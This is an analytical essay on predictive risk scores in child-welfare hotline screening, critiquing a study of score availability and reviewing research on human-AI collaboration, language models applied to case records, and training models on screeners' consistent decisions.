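*Y* is the screen-in rate, *Morning* is 1 for morning sessions and 0 for afternoon ones, and *Post* is 1 after the launch and 0 before it. In the example, *b*₀ is 40, *b*₁ is 10, *b*₂ is -1, and *b*₃, the effect of the score, is -5. The method subtracts the lasting 10-point gap between sessions, so morning and afternoon teams don't have to receive similar calls. But it assumes that, without the score, both rates would have changed by the same amount. That assumption would fail if, for example, schools reopened after the pandemic and their calls mostly reached afternoon teams.

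The county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which sessions before the launch took place in the morning. In the example, the 50 and the 40 would be unknown. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their discussion that this problem made a difference-in-differences estimator "impossible to implement", although their abstract says the study used one.

Without the missing figures from before the launch, we can't tell whether the score raised or lowered the share of children that morning teams screened in. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent. If morning teams had always screened in 15 points more than afternoon teams, the score lowered their rate by 4 points, but if the two rates had been the same before the launch, it raised the morning rate by 11 points.

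Several features of the process give reason to expect a lasting gap between morning and afternoon sessions. Morning teams handle calls from the previous evening, while calls made during the morning tend to reach afternoon teams. When a team runs out of time, its remaining referrals may move to a later session on a quiet day, but on a busy day the supervisor decides them alone. Workers also choose sessions to suit their own schedules. Still, the average risk score was 11 in both sessions, and the recorded differences between referrals were mostly small. Parental substance abuse, for instance, appeared in 21 percent of afternoon referrals and 19 percent of morning ones. But these records can't show whether the callers described equally serious events.

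### Small changes at the low end

The data cover 129,479 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each representing one child on one referral. The main estimates of the effect of making the score available use only the 22,804 observations with a known supervisor. They compare children whose teams could see the score with all the others, who apparently include children referred before the launch. Judging by the precision of the estimates, only about 2,400 observations involved teams that could see the score.

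Overall, the screen-in rate was 3.6 percentage points lower when the score was available (standard error 1.1). The rates below, broken down by risk category, come from the researchers' simplest model, which makes no other adjustments.

| Risk label | Screened in, no score | Screened in, score available | Formally investigated, no score | Formally investigated, score available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
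| Very low | 45.8% | 40.0% | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| Low | 51.6% | 46.6% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Medium | 54.8% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| High | 48.0% | 49.8% | 18.8% | 23.5% |
| Very high | 34.3% | 35.4% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The screen-in rate fell by 5 or 6 points in the three lower categories and hardly changed in the other two. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that in Northampton County, by contrast, access to a score mostly affected the children at highest predicted risk.

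The evidence for this fall is weaker in the fullest model, which also controls for the supervisor, the type of allegation, who called and the exact day. The effect for very-low-risk children shrinks to 3.7 points (standard error 2.3) and is no longer statistically significant. Comparing referrals from the same day removes changes over time, but not any lasting difference between morning and afternoon teams.

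Haim and Vaithianathan also report that access to the score made screened-in cases more likely to go to the less intrusive track, but their own figures on score availability give this little support. About 70 percent of screened-in children went to that track without the score, and 68 percent with it. Among very-low-risk children the share rose slightly, from 80 to 82 percent, while among high-risk children it fell from 61 to 52 percent. A direct comparison of sessions after the launch gives the claim more support, since morning teams sent about 71 percent of their screened-in cases to the less intrusive track and afternoon teams sent 54 percent, but that gap could have existed for years before the launch.

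Teams with the score were no more likely to dismiss high-risk children, but they sent more of them for formal investigation. In all of the models, this change differed significantly from the change among very-low-risk children.

The paper's other main comparison is between cases where teams chose to use the score and cases where they didn't. The direction of the difference depends on the sample. Among 12,243 observations after the launch, teams screened in 46 percent of children when they used the tool and 39 percent when they didn't. In a smaller sample of 6,845, the rate was 6 points lower with the tool. The first result may reflect the time of day, because only morning teams could see a score and they screened in more children anyway.

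### What agreement with the score measures

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool improved decisions, mainly by reducing the number of screened-in children who were not at risk. But they use the tool's scores to identify those children. A team that dismisses more low-scoring children will therefore do better on this measure, regardless of what callers reported.

Of every 100 very-low-risk children in the table, teams without the score screened in about 46 and teams with it about 40. Those six extra dismissals raise agreement with the score by the same amount whatever the calls were about. If the calls were about untidy houses, the score probably saved some families a pointless visit, but if they were serious first allegations against parents with clean records, it put children in danger.

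The researchers recognise that the model's predictions, made without the facts of the current referral, do not fully match the legal standard for screening, which concerns imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. State rules also require a formal investigation of sexual abuse allegations, so a team must order one even when this conflicts with the model's prediction, as it would for a child with a score of 2. In Grimon and Mills' county, workers' training before the trial included an example like this and the reverse, in which a child had a long history but the allegation didn't amount to abuse or neglect.

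Without the score, teams screened in 34 percent of very-high-risk children, a smaller share than in any other category. They may have missed alarming histories, or, as in Douglas County, they may have seen little point in a second assessment of families who already had an open case. Such families accounted for 14 percent of all referrals and probably tend to score high. When the researchers adjust for open cases, allegations and who called, the gap in screening rates between very-high-risk and very-low-risk children shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 6. The remaining gap could reflect details of the calls or poor screening.

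Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. They argue that a model trained on removals may capture the legal standard indirectly, because removal decisions rest on a fuller account of the facts and the law. However, that account may include events from long after the call.

Removals are also a narrow standard for judging investigations. In the sessions after the launch, teams screened in about 42 percent of children, while only about 2 percent of all children in those sessions were removed within two years. Even if every removed child had been screened in, removals would justify only about one in twenty decisions to screen a child in.

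Agreement with the score measures how closely decisions follow a family's recorded history, which is worth knowing if teams read the files inconsistently. The researchers also argue that going against the score is a mistake when new information doesn't substantially change the assessment of risk. They may be right, but teams have to judge when it does, and the study doesn't test how well they make that judgment.

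Later events offer little evidence on whether the extra agreement helped children. Removals within 75 days were almost three times as common when teams used the tool, at 0.36 percent compared with 0.13 percent. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that this may reflect better targeting of the most serious cases. But the percentages represent about 16 children with the tool and 10 without, and teams chose when to use it.

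The figures for repeat referrals contradict each other. Children whose teams used the tool were 3 points less likely to be referred again within 720 days in one comparison and 5 points more likely in another. The referral data end 624 days after the launch, so unless the researchers had later records, they could not have followed any child referred after the launch for the full period. Use of the tool rose over time, so the children whose teams used it probably had less time to be referred again. This could make the tool appear to reduce repeat referrals even if it had no effect.

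### Why the score's influence faded

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were concentrated in the early months and then weakened, but they give no figures for the decline. They suggest that screeners may have learned what they could from the score or started to disregard it.

Recorded use of the tool increased over time, contrary to the impression the researchers got from talking to screeners. Teams were therefore probably not ignoring the tool in the simplest way, by no longer opening it. In a separate analysis, the researchers compared children just above and just below the points where the label changes. Children just inside the red "very high" category were more likely to be screened in and formally investigated than those just inside the orange "high" one, though their predicted risk was almost the same. This suggests that at least some teams paid attention to the display.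 Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and one seemed to have the opposite effect, so some of the difference could be chance. The evidence would be more convincing if the difference appeared in morning sessions and not in afternoon ones.

Learning and habit are harder to tell apart. Suppose that at first teams screen in 40 percent of low-scoring children when they can see the score and 46 percent when they can't, and that a year later the gap has disappeared. If workers have learned which histories produce low scores, they will apply that knowledge in the afternoon too, and both rates might be 40 percent. If the morning teams have gone back to their old routine, both might be 46 percent. An analyst who looks only at the gap would see it disappear in both cases.

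The researchers could partly separate these explanations by tracking decisions in each session after the launch, since they have labels for many sessions in that period. Afternoon decisions moving towards the score would suggest learning, and morning decisions moving away from it would suggest habit. The paper doesn't report this comparison, which would also have to account for other changes that affected both sessions, such as a shift in the kinds of calls.

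Haim and Vaithianathan defend their comparison of sessions by arguing that workers saw the score too rarely, and over too short a period, to learn much from it. If so, learning can't explain much of the decline in the score's influence either. Habit seems a better guess, because teams used the tool more while it influenced them less. Eiermann and colleagues found something similar in Douglas County, where teams opened the score as instructed but usually kept the decision they had already made.

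Workers might also have learned about the tool's limits. A team that has seen several low scores alongside frightening calls may stop treating a low score as reassurance. It would then agree with the score less often because its judgement had improved. To distinguish this from a return to old habits, researchers would need to know what the callers said and what happened to the children, but the study's data include only coded allegations and a few agency outcomes.

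The change may also have had nothing to do with the workers. The researchers mention that the model, which they trained on referrals from 2010 to 2014, may have become less accurate after the pandemic. They could test this by checking whether its scores predicted removals equally well for earlier and later referrals, using follow-up periods of the same length. Some of the apparent decline could also be noise, because the early effects were only a few points, with wide margins of error.

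As a remedy, they propose a default like Allegheny's, under which teams would screen in every high-risk or very-high-risk child unless they explained why not. About 35 percent of children in the sessions after the launch had one of these labels, and teams without the score dismissed more than half of such children. If teams always followed the default, they would investigate roughly 20 more of every 100 children referred, some of whom would already have a caseworker.

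## Experiments on using information the model lacks

Field studies can't easily show how well screeners judge when new information justifies going against the score, because researchers rarely know everything the caller said. In an experiment, researchers decide what the person and the model each know, and they can check every answer. But most of these experiments concern things like house prices, where a mistake harms nobody.

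### Three hidden facts about a house

Holstein and colleagues asked 664 American adults to predict what houses in an unnamed town had sold for. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model built without three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. The researchers put the model's accuracy at about 70 percent, compared with 81 percent for a version with all eight facts, so participants who used the missing facts well could improve considerably on its predictions.

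Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each prediction, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. The three facts the model lacked pointed to a higher price for half of the houses and a lower one for the rest, so nobody could succeed by always predicting a higher price than the model did. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get no prompt, a single notice at the start that listed the three facts, or the notice plus a reminder with every house.

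Participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,800 on average. The margin was $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with the single notice and $20,200 with reminders, but neither prompt made a statistically significant difference. People had mostly worked out for themselves which facts were useful, and 80 percent mentioned at least one fact hidden from the model when they described their approach. All participants saw the model's predictions, so the experiment can't show whether they did better than they would have without them.

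The reminders did change how participants reached their answers. Holstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct each participant's predictions from the model's prediction and the three hidden facts. With reminders, the average squared error of this reconstruction fell to almost half, entirely because of participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. They conclude that reminders led these participants to combine the model's prediction with the hidden facts instead of using their own approach.

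That may be partly right, but the average weights these participants put on the model and the hidden facts hardly changed. The participants mainly applied them more consistently. Each group had only about 57 such participants, and a few wild guesses can greatly inflate a squared error, so the reminders may just have prevented some erratic predictions.

The single notice slightly increased errors among less experienced participants. The researchers suspect that it made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it. The evidence is weak, because the result only just reached statistical significance and the analysis didn't account for each participant making 12 predictions.

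Douglas County's one-off training resembled the single notice, and staff still thought afterward that criminal records raised the score. Showing a short list of what the model does and doesn't include beside every score would be closer to the reminders. Holstein and colleagues expect prompts to help more in screening, where workers face hundreds of items instead of eight and get little feedback.

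The lack of feedback could also make prompts riskier. Less experienced participants who saw a prompt began using the heating type during practice. Heating type predicts price fairly well on its own but adds little once the other facts are known. By the test these participants had stopped using it, presumably because they had learned from the true prices that it didn't help. A screener who started giving weight to a useless detail in calls might never discover that it was useless.

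Some details are harder to judge than the number of bathrooms. The researchers warn that a person's ability to read someone's emotional state may depend on a shared background, so prompting people to consider it could worsen existing biases. They also cite research in which people who had to write down their criteria switched to ones that were easier to explain but less reliable. Allegheny's written justifications could have the same effect, since a supervisor may find it easier to write "no injury reported" than to explain why a caller's hesitation was troubling.

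### A photograph the model never saw

A photograph can show things that are hard to record in a database, such as how well someone has looked after a house. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues studied how people use such extra information. Their later journal article, *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025), compares people who had a photograph with people who didn't.

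The model predicted asking prices from each house's street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants saw the same data, and a randomly chosen group also saw a photograph of the outside. Participants made their own prediction for each of 15 houses, then saw the model's prediction and gave a final answer. The table shows the average error for the 101 people in the analysis.

| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
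|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person using the model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone when they had the photograph, a result called complementarity. Without the photograph, their small advantage over the model could easily have been chance. Even with it, people alone did much worse than the model, yet their input improved the final answer. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study similarly made more mistakes than a simple rule but knew something the rule left out.

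Most of the photograph's benefit was lost when people combined their own estimates with the model's. The photograph reduced the error in their own estimates by about $50,800, but the error in their final answers by only $12,100. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because part of what people can learn about price from a photograph can also be inferred from the house's size and address, which the model had.

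Participants also often failed to recognise when their own prediction was better than the model's. If those with the photograph had always chosen the closer of the two predictions, their average error would have been about $101,000, or $62,000 less than the model's. They achieved 45 percent of that possible gain, while those without the photograph achieved 34 percent of a smaller possible gain. Participants with the photograph then lost almost half of what they had gained by giving final answers in other cases that were worse than the model's.

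This is good evidence that people can use private information alongside a model that outperforms them overall. But the statistical test accounts for chance in who took part, not in which 15 houses they saw, and different houses might have given a different margin. Hemmer and colleagues also removed 19 of the 120 people they recruited, including outliers and those who entered impossible prices, whereas a county can't leave out its screeners' worst decisions.

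The photographs were also dependable. Everyone in the group had one for every house, and a pilot study had checked that they were likely to help. A caller, however, may be mistaken, vague or angry with the family, so a screener has to judge what a detail means and whether it is true.

### Giving one's own view a fixed weight

Participants may have lost much of the photograph's value because they weren't selective enough about when to depart from the model. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, identify a habit they call naïve advice weighting, which would have this effect. People tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they know anything the algorithm doesn't.

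Suppose a screener gives equal weight to her own estimate and the model's. The invented figures below are chances, out of 100, that a child will be removed.

| | Decisive call | Call that adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 20 | 20 |
| Screener's own estimate | 80 | 60 |
| Best estimate from all the information | 80 | 20 |
| Equal-weight average | 50 | 40 |

For the family with the decisive call, the caseworker has heard relevant information that the model lacks, and her own estimate is right. Averaging it with the model's score moves her only halfway from that score to the right answer. The other call contains nothing new, and her estimate of 60 comes from skimming the file in a hurry. The model's score already reflects the file accurately, so averaging the two leaves her 20 points too high.

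No other fixed weight would be right for both calls. If she relied entirely on her own estimate, she would be right about the decisive call but 40 points off on the empty one. If she relied entirely on the model, she would be right about the empty call but 60 points off on the decisive one. She needs to start from the model's estimate of 20 and adjust it for what the caller added, which would justify a rise of 60 points for the decisive call and none for the empty one.

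In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. As Balakrishnan and colleagues expected, participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which the researchers report increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, they told participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it. This helped participants tell when to depart from its predictions, and error fell by 25 percent. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, which reduced error by 34 percent.

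These results are a reason to question Allegheny's decision to tell its staff little about the model. The county feared that staff would manipulate the inputs. The results don't address that concern, because participants in an experiment about product demand had no motive to manipulate anything, but they suggest that secrecy has a drawback. The county could reveal which kinds of record the model uses and withhold the weights to make manipulation harder.

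A large reduction in prediction error could change many screening decisions or hardly any, because each decision is yes or no. If the county investigates whenever the estimate reaches 45, the averages in the table lead to the right decision for both families. With a threshold of 55, the screener would wrongly dismiss the family with the decisive call, and with a threshold of 35, she would investigate the other family unnecessarily.

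Telling screeners to adjust only for private information also depends on the model processing the records correctly. During Allegheny's technical fault, the model could have missed all four earlier referrals on Daniel's mother. A screener following this advice would have ignored them too, believing the score already included them. She would need a way to check which records the model had found before relying on the score to account for that history.

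Another option is to use a formula to weight the human and AI predictions. In *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, Liu and Steyvers gave people and an AI different information about the same problem, and they propose combining the predictions according to the quality of each side's information. A researcher can measure that quality in a counting task, but at a hotline someone would first have to judge how informative a particular call was, which screeners find difficult.

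### Counting the same evidence twice

A screener who adjusts the score only for what she hears can still adjust it too much if the call and the records are evidence of the same thing. Daniel's mother was hard to follow on the phone. The model has no data on that, but it may have data on her contact with a treatment service. If both reflect the same drug problem, the score already accounts for some of what the nurse noticed.

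Suppose families like hers normally have a 10 percent chance of a removal, and evidence of a drug problem multiplies the odds by four. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31 percent. If the screener treats the phone call as new evidence and multiplies by four again, the odds become 16:9, or 64 percent. The right answer is probably between the two, since incoherence on Monday also suggests that the problem is current.

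Holstein and colleagues looked for this kind of double counting and didn't find it. The obvious candidate was the heating type, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type, so participants had little reason to use it. The researchers point out that double counting is hard to diagnose in practice. An analyst needs a record of a detail to measure how much it overlaps with the model's data, and details are usually called unobservables because nobody has recorded them.

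Radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information and didn't allow for the overlap between the two, according to the abstract of a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The researchers concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually best to assign a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. In one respect, this is the most worrying result for screening, because radiologists are trained professionals, whereas online participants may misuse an algorithm's advice just because they are inexperienced.

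*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out mathematically when a person and an AI together can do better than either alone. If the AI is too weak, it makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from misusing its advice outweighs the benefit, and if it is very strong, it does better without the person. The pair can do better than either alone only when the AI's strength is between those two points. That range narrows from both ends as their information overlaps more, so even a weak AI helps when overlap is low.

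A hotline screener partly controls how much her own estimate overlaps with the model's score. She can open most of the records the model uses, so the overlap will be large if she spends her time on the file and much smaller if she concentrates on the call. The meeting notes from Grimon and Mills' trial contain hints of a shift toward the call. Such a shift would reduce double counting, but it would also make her less able to notice a faulty score.

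*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) used data from four tasks in which people stated their confidence in an answer before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The more information the AI's predictions added to people's own decisions, the more they improved people's accuracy. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the idea that a risk score helps most where screeners have read the records badly.

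A more recent fact-checking experiment gives little support for routinely pairing people with an AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, mostly because they overestimated how reliable their own information was. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing beyond the benefit of dividing up the cases.

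Allegheny's defaults look a little like this arrangement, since the tool suggests a decision for very high and very low scores and leaves the rest to screeners. The comparison fails because of target mismatch. In fact-checking, the person and the AI both judge whether a claim is true, but even a very low risk score doesn't settle whether a call needs an investigation.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever was better alone. When the AI was already better than the person, adding the person often reduced performance. Hemmer and colleagues' result with the photograph is the kind of exception that screening needs, because the people were less accurate than the model but had useful information that it lacked.

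### Practising on screening decisions

An experiment on screening itself has no correct answer to compare decisions with. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) points out that most research on reliance assumes an answer that matches both what the model predicts and what the person is trying to achieve, but social work often has none.

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) studied how people reach their decisions. They define critical use as the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that only the person has. In a randomized online experiment, novices did quick, low-stakes practice in child maltreatment screening with an AI's predictions. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. The novices' explanations show that they used the written account of each case, which the AI didn't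 have, to decide when to rely on its prediction.

This suggests that people can learn to consider information beyond a score fairly quickly, without years of hotline experience. It fits the evidence from Allegheny's technical fault, when junior and temporary screeners departed from scores that were too low about as often as senior screeners did.

However, resembling an experienced worker is a weaker standard than being right. If Douglas County's teams were wrong to discount what young children said, a trainee who learned to disagree with the score in the same cases would have learned the same mistake.

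Online practice also leaves out much of what affects an override at work. The novices had no supervisor who might question a dismissal, no queue of other calls, and no child who might be hurt if they were wrong. A trainee who confidently overrides a high score in an exercise might follow it at the hotline because following the score is easier to defend afterwards. The opposite could also happen, since real responsibility may make people read more carefully.

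A county could test its own training more directly with pairs of invented referrals that have the same records and the same score. In one referral, the caller would add a detail that is important according to both experienced workers and outcome data. In the other, the caller would add an equally vivid detail that makes no difference to the risk. A screener who makes good use of information the model lacks should depart from the score only for the first referral. A screener who gives her own impressions a fixed weight would probably depart from it by a similar amount in both.

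## Giving the model the screener's information

An agency can narrow the gap by training screeners to correct a score for what it leaves out. It could also change the model so that there is less to correct, either by adding what people have written about a family to the model's inputs or by using screeners' past decisions to train the model on what they look for.

ACF describes predictive risk models as relying on information already in agencies' case management systems. The think tank FREOPP claims that many tools also use details from the person making the report. But those details can enter a model as yes-or-no flags, as they do in Allegheny, without the model processing the report's text. Case notes have received little more attention than that text. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) examined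 50 publications and found that most took no account of caseworkers' perspectives, such as those in their notes.

### Predictions from caseworkers' notes

Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested whether notes would improve predictions. They worked with a Midwestern agency whose family preservation team helps parents get their children back. They tried to predict whether the children returned to their parents in 277 families that left the programme between November 2018 and March 2022. More than 80 percent did.

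The researchers had scores from two standard risk assessments, one completed by parents about their attitudes to raising children and one completed by caseworkers about how the family was functioning. They also had the caseworkers' notes, which averaged about 3,300 words per family. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, to measure how much of each family's notes belonged to each of 19 topics. They then trained 14 models on different combinations of scores and notes.

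The table compares the best model of each kind on families that were not in its training data. The counts are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| | Risk scores only | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the test | 44 | 84 |
| Children who did not return home | 6 | 14 |
| Of those, how many the model identified | 1 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 70% |

The 86 percent accuracy means little, because a model that predicted a return home for every family would have been just as accurate. The notes-only model found 5 of the 14 families whose children stayed away, but it also wrongly picked out 16 families whose children went home. Choosing 21 of the 84 families at random would find at least 5 of the 14 about one time in four. Models that combined notes with scores did no better than models that used scores alone.

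Moon and colleagues conclude that notes can't be used to predict these outcomes, although the notes contain signals that are missing from the scores. In the notes, they found accounts of a parent who couldn't keep a job for more than a month, and of how parents and children behaved together during visits. Most of this detail was lost in the topic model, which could show that a family's notes were largely about visits, but not whether the visits went well. Because of this loss, and because the study included so few families, it is a weak test of whether text can help.

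### From the call to the case notes

A model that did well on caseworkers' notes could do much worse on hotline reports, which are shorter and less certain. A hotline report describes one phone call, often from someone who knows only some of the facts, while a caseworker's notes cover months of meetings with people whose home she has probably seen.

Notes may also help a model by revealing the decision it is supposed to predict, but this would be no use at a hotline. In the Midwestern agency, caseworkers used their notes as evidence when they recommended whether a child should go home. Similarly, an investigator who has decided to open a case will write a summary explaining why. A model could predict the decision very well from that summary, but the summary doesn't exist when Daniel's school nurse calls. And since agencies write such notes only about families they have taken on, the training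 data would leave out the reports that screeners dismissed.

Both kinds of text can leave out details. Moon and colleagues found that when caseworkers drove children to visits, one might record the children's emotions while others recorded only the arrangements. Caseworkers also left out details when there was a criminal investigation. A missing detail could mean that nothing happened, that the writer didn't think it worth recording, or that it was left out for legal reasons, and a model can't distinguish between these cases.

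### Language models on investigation records

Language models keep much more of a sentence's meaning than topic models do. Because case records are confidential, researchers have mainly tried small models that can run on an agency's own computers.

In *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025) tested such models on investigation summaries from Michigan. The four tasks were to identify whether a summary showed domestic violence, substance-related problems, opioids or firearms. The researchers measured agreement with existing labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.74 on domestic violence and between 0.93 and 0.96 on the other three tasks. Half of the 500 summaries for each task were positive, so a kappa of 0.74 means that the model's classification differed from the label for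 about 13% of summaries.

Domestic violence is harder because it depends more on context. The researchers point out that "mother's boyfriend" can describe a source of protection or of danger, and Daniel's screener would want to know which. The opioid and firearm labels, by contrast, came from earlier programs that searched for particular terms, so a high score on those labels partly shows that the model could match a good word list.

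Errors would also matter more at a hotline, where most reports won't involve the problem in question. Suppose 10 of 100 reports involve domestic violence, and the model is wrong 13 percent of the time both for those reports and for the rest. It would correctly flag about 9 reports and wrongly flag about 12.

Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, asked a model to name the substances in investigation narratives from one Midwestern state. A human reviewer agreed in 92 to 100 percent of cases when the model reported alcohol, cannabis, opioids, stimulants or sedatives, but in only 56 percent for hallucinogens and 35 percent for inhalants. In one narrative the model treated tubes for snorting cocaine and heroin as evidence of inhalant abuse, and in another it treated acid used to prepare crack cocaine as LSD.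 The reviewer mostly checked records in which the model had named a substance, so these figures reflect false alarms more than missed substances.

In two runs on about 15,000 records, the model gave different answers about stimulants for about 8 percent of them. If such answers fed into a risk score, a family's score could change without any change in the report. Perron and colleagues distinguish clear statements, such as a positive drug test, from second-hand ones, such as a neighbour's concern about possible drug use. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to vague wording in second-hand statements, and hotline reports probably contain a lot of it.

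None of this work tests a model at screening. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used a language model at a large Canadian agency to track whether families already receiving services were meeting their goals. The model could signal progress, but it missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, the ones staff would have wanted help with. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) uses hotline data, but as a table of ages, earlier referrals and allegation flags. It has language models write a program that predicts new referrals from that table, so the models never read what a caller said.

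These studies give good reason to think that a small model could turn a written report into a more detailed set of flags than Allegheny's fourteen. They don't show that it could judge whether the report is true, or that the extra flags would improve a forecast.

### Learning from decisions that screeners agree on

If the model read the report, it would have more information but would still predict removals. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) try to correct the target instead. They reason that if almost every screener would investigate a certain kind of family, there is probably a danger worth investigating, even if such cases seldom end in a removal. Each referral has only one screener's decision on record, so the researchers have to infer where screeners would agree.

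1. They train a model to predict the screener's decision from the recorded data.
2. They keep the referrals for which the model is at least 95 percent sure of the decision and the screener did decide that way.
3. They check that this certainty doesn't come from just one or two screeners. For each screener, they calculate how the prediction would shift if her past decisions counted slightly more. A referral stays in the group if no screener could shift the prediction noticeably, or if the influence is spread over several screeners who mostly push the same way.
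4. They build a new set of labels. For referrals in the high-agreement group, the label is the screener's decision. For all others, it is whether a removal followed.
5. They train the final model on these labels.

The new label is the screener's decision for referrals in the high-agreement group and the removal outcome for all others. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this brings the labels closer to the true target on average whenever the decision is a better guide to that target than the removal outcome is within the high-agreement group.

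An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose *A* contains 100 referrals that screeners investigated, and 10 of the children were later removed. If 70 of the children, including those 10, needed a visit, the screeners' decisions label 70 children correctly. Removals label only 40 correctly, the 10 who were removed and the 30 who needed no visit. But if only 30 children needed a visit, including the same 10, the decisions are correct for 30 and removals for 80. The data can't show how many children needed a visit.

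The researchers tried the method on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a tool. They judged the results on two outcomes that they hadn't used to train any of the models, whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the agency offered the family services. They looked at the quarter of investigated referrals that each model rated highest. A model trained only on removals did poorly at identifying families who later received services or had an allegation substantiated. A model trained only on screeners' decisions did much better on both but worse on removals. The model trained on the combined labels came close to having both advantages, since it predicted removals about as well as the first model and did considerably better on services and substantiation.

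This is useful evidence that screeners were responding to something in the records that a removal model does not capture. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the two extra outcomes are also decisions by agency staff, who may share the screeners' beliefs about which histories call for intervention.

The model also learns nothing about the call from this method, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. If screeners' decisions on some group of families depended on what callers said, nobody could predict those decisions from the records with 95 percent certainty, and the families would not be in *A*. The model learns what screeners conclude from a family's history, which reduces target mismatch, but it still doesn't have the nurse's account of Daniel being hungry in the mornings.

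### When every expert makes the same mistake

Agreement among staff is a poor guide if they are all wrong for the same reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with real emergency room data and 20 simulated staff who decided which patients should have priority. The table shows how often each model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't.

| How the simulated staff treat women | Trained on outcomes only | Trained on combined labels |
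|---|---|---|
| Half of the staff deny priority to every woman | 79.5% | 81.6% |
| All of the staff wrongly turn away 80% of women who need priority | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| One person sees 95% of the women and denies them all | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| All of the staff deny priority to every woman | 79.5% | 60.2% |

The method copies only decisions that are nearly certain, so it does not reproduce a prejudice that only some staff hold, or that all of them act on usually but not always. But it fully reproduces a prejudice that all staff always act on. This exception is worrying because colleagues are unlikely to point out a mistake they all make.

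A shared mistake would be especially hard to find among families whom screeners always dismiss. The researchers say their method can help with these families, because selective labels leave a standard model with almost no outcomes to learn from. But that also leaves almost no outcomes that could show the screeners were wrong. If every screener dismissed reports of truancy about fifteen-year-olds, and some of those children were in danger, the model would learn to give them all low scores.

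De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the new labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation where everyone turned away every woman, the gap between the sexes' selection rates changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the other simulations. In Allegheny, the share of top-rated referrals that involved a Black child was 50 percent with the new labels and 49 percent without them. This is reassuring about race, but the check can only find bias against groups that somebody has thought to compare.

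In a county that already uses a score, screeners may agree partly because they have all seen the same number or the same default. If the county then trained a new model on their agreement, it could pass on the old model's mistakes as expert opinion. The Allegheny data avoid this problem because they predate the tool.

### A better model can be a weaker check

If the technical problems were solved and the model could read the caller's report as well as the records, it would probably make fewer mistakes, but more of them would be mistakes the screener also makes. A caller who lied convincingly would mislead both, and both might overlook a danger the caller mentioned only in passing.

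In this invented example, a screener misjudges 20 of 100 referrals. A model that uses only the records misjudges 30, and its mistakes are independent of hers. A model that also uses the report misjudges 20, but she also misjudges 15 of those.

| | Records only | Records and report |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Both are wrong | 6 | 15 |
| They disagree | 38 | 10 |
| Her mistakes that a disagreement could reveal | 14 | 5 |

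A county that followed the model without a screener should choose the one that reads the report. If a screener looked again whenever she and the model disagreed, and always got it right the second time, the only mistakes left would be those they had both made. There would be 6 with the records-only model and 15 with the model that reads the report, which is more accurate but complements her less because it shares more of her mistakes.

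The example probably overstates how much second looks help. With the records-only model, the screener would have to reopen 38 of every 100 referrals, and the Douglas County recordings suggest that she would usually keep her decision. If she never changed her mind, she would make 20 mistakes with either model. A county whose screeners rarely reconsider would therefore lose little by using a model that resembles them, though it would also gain little unless they relied on the model more.

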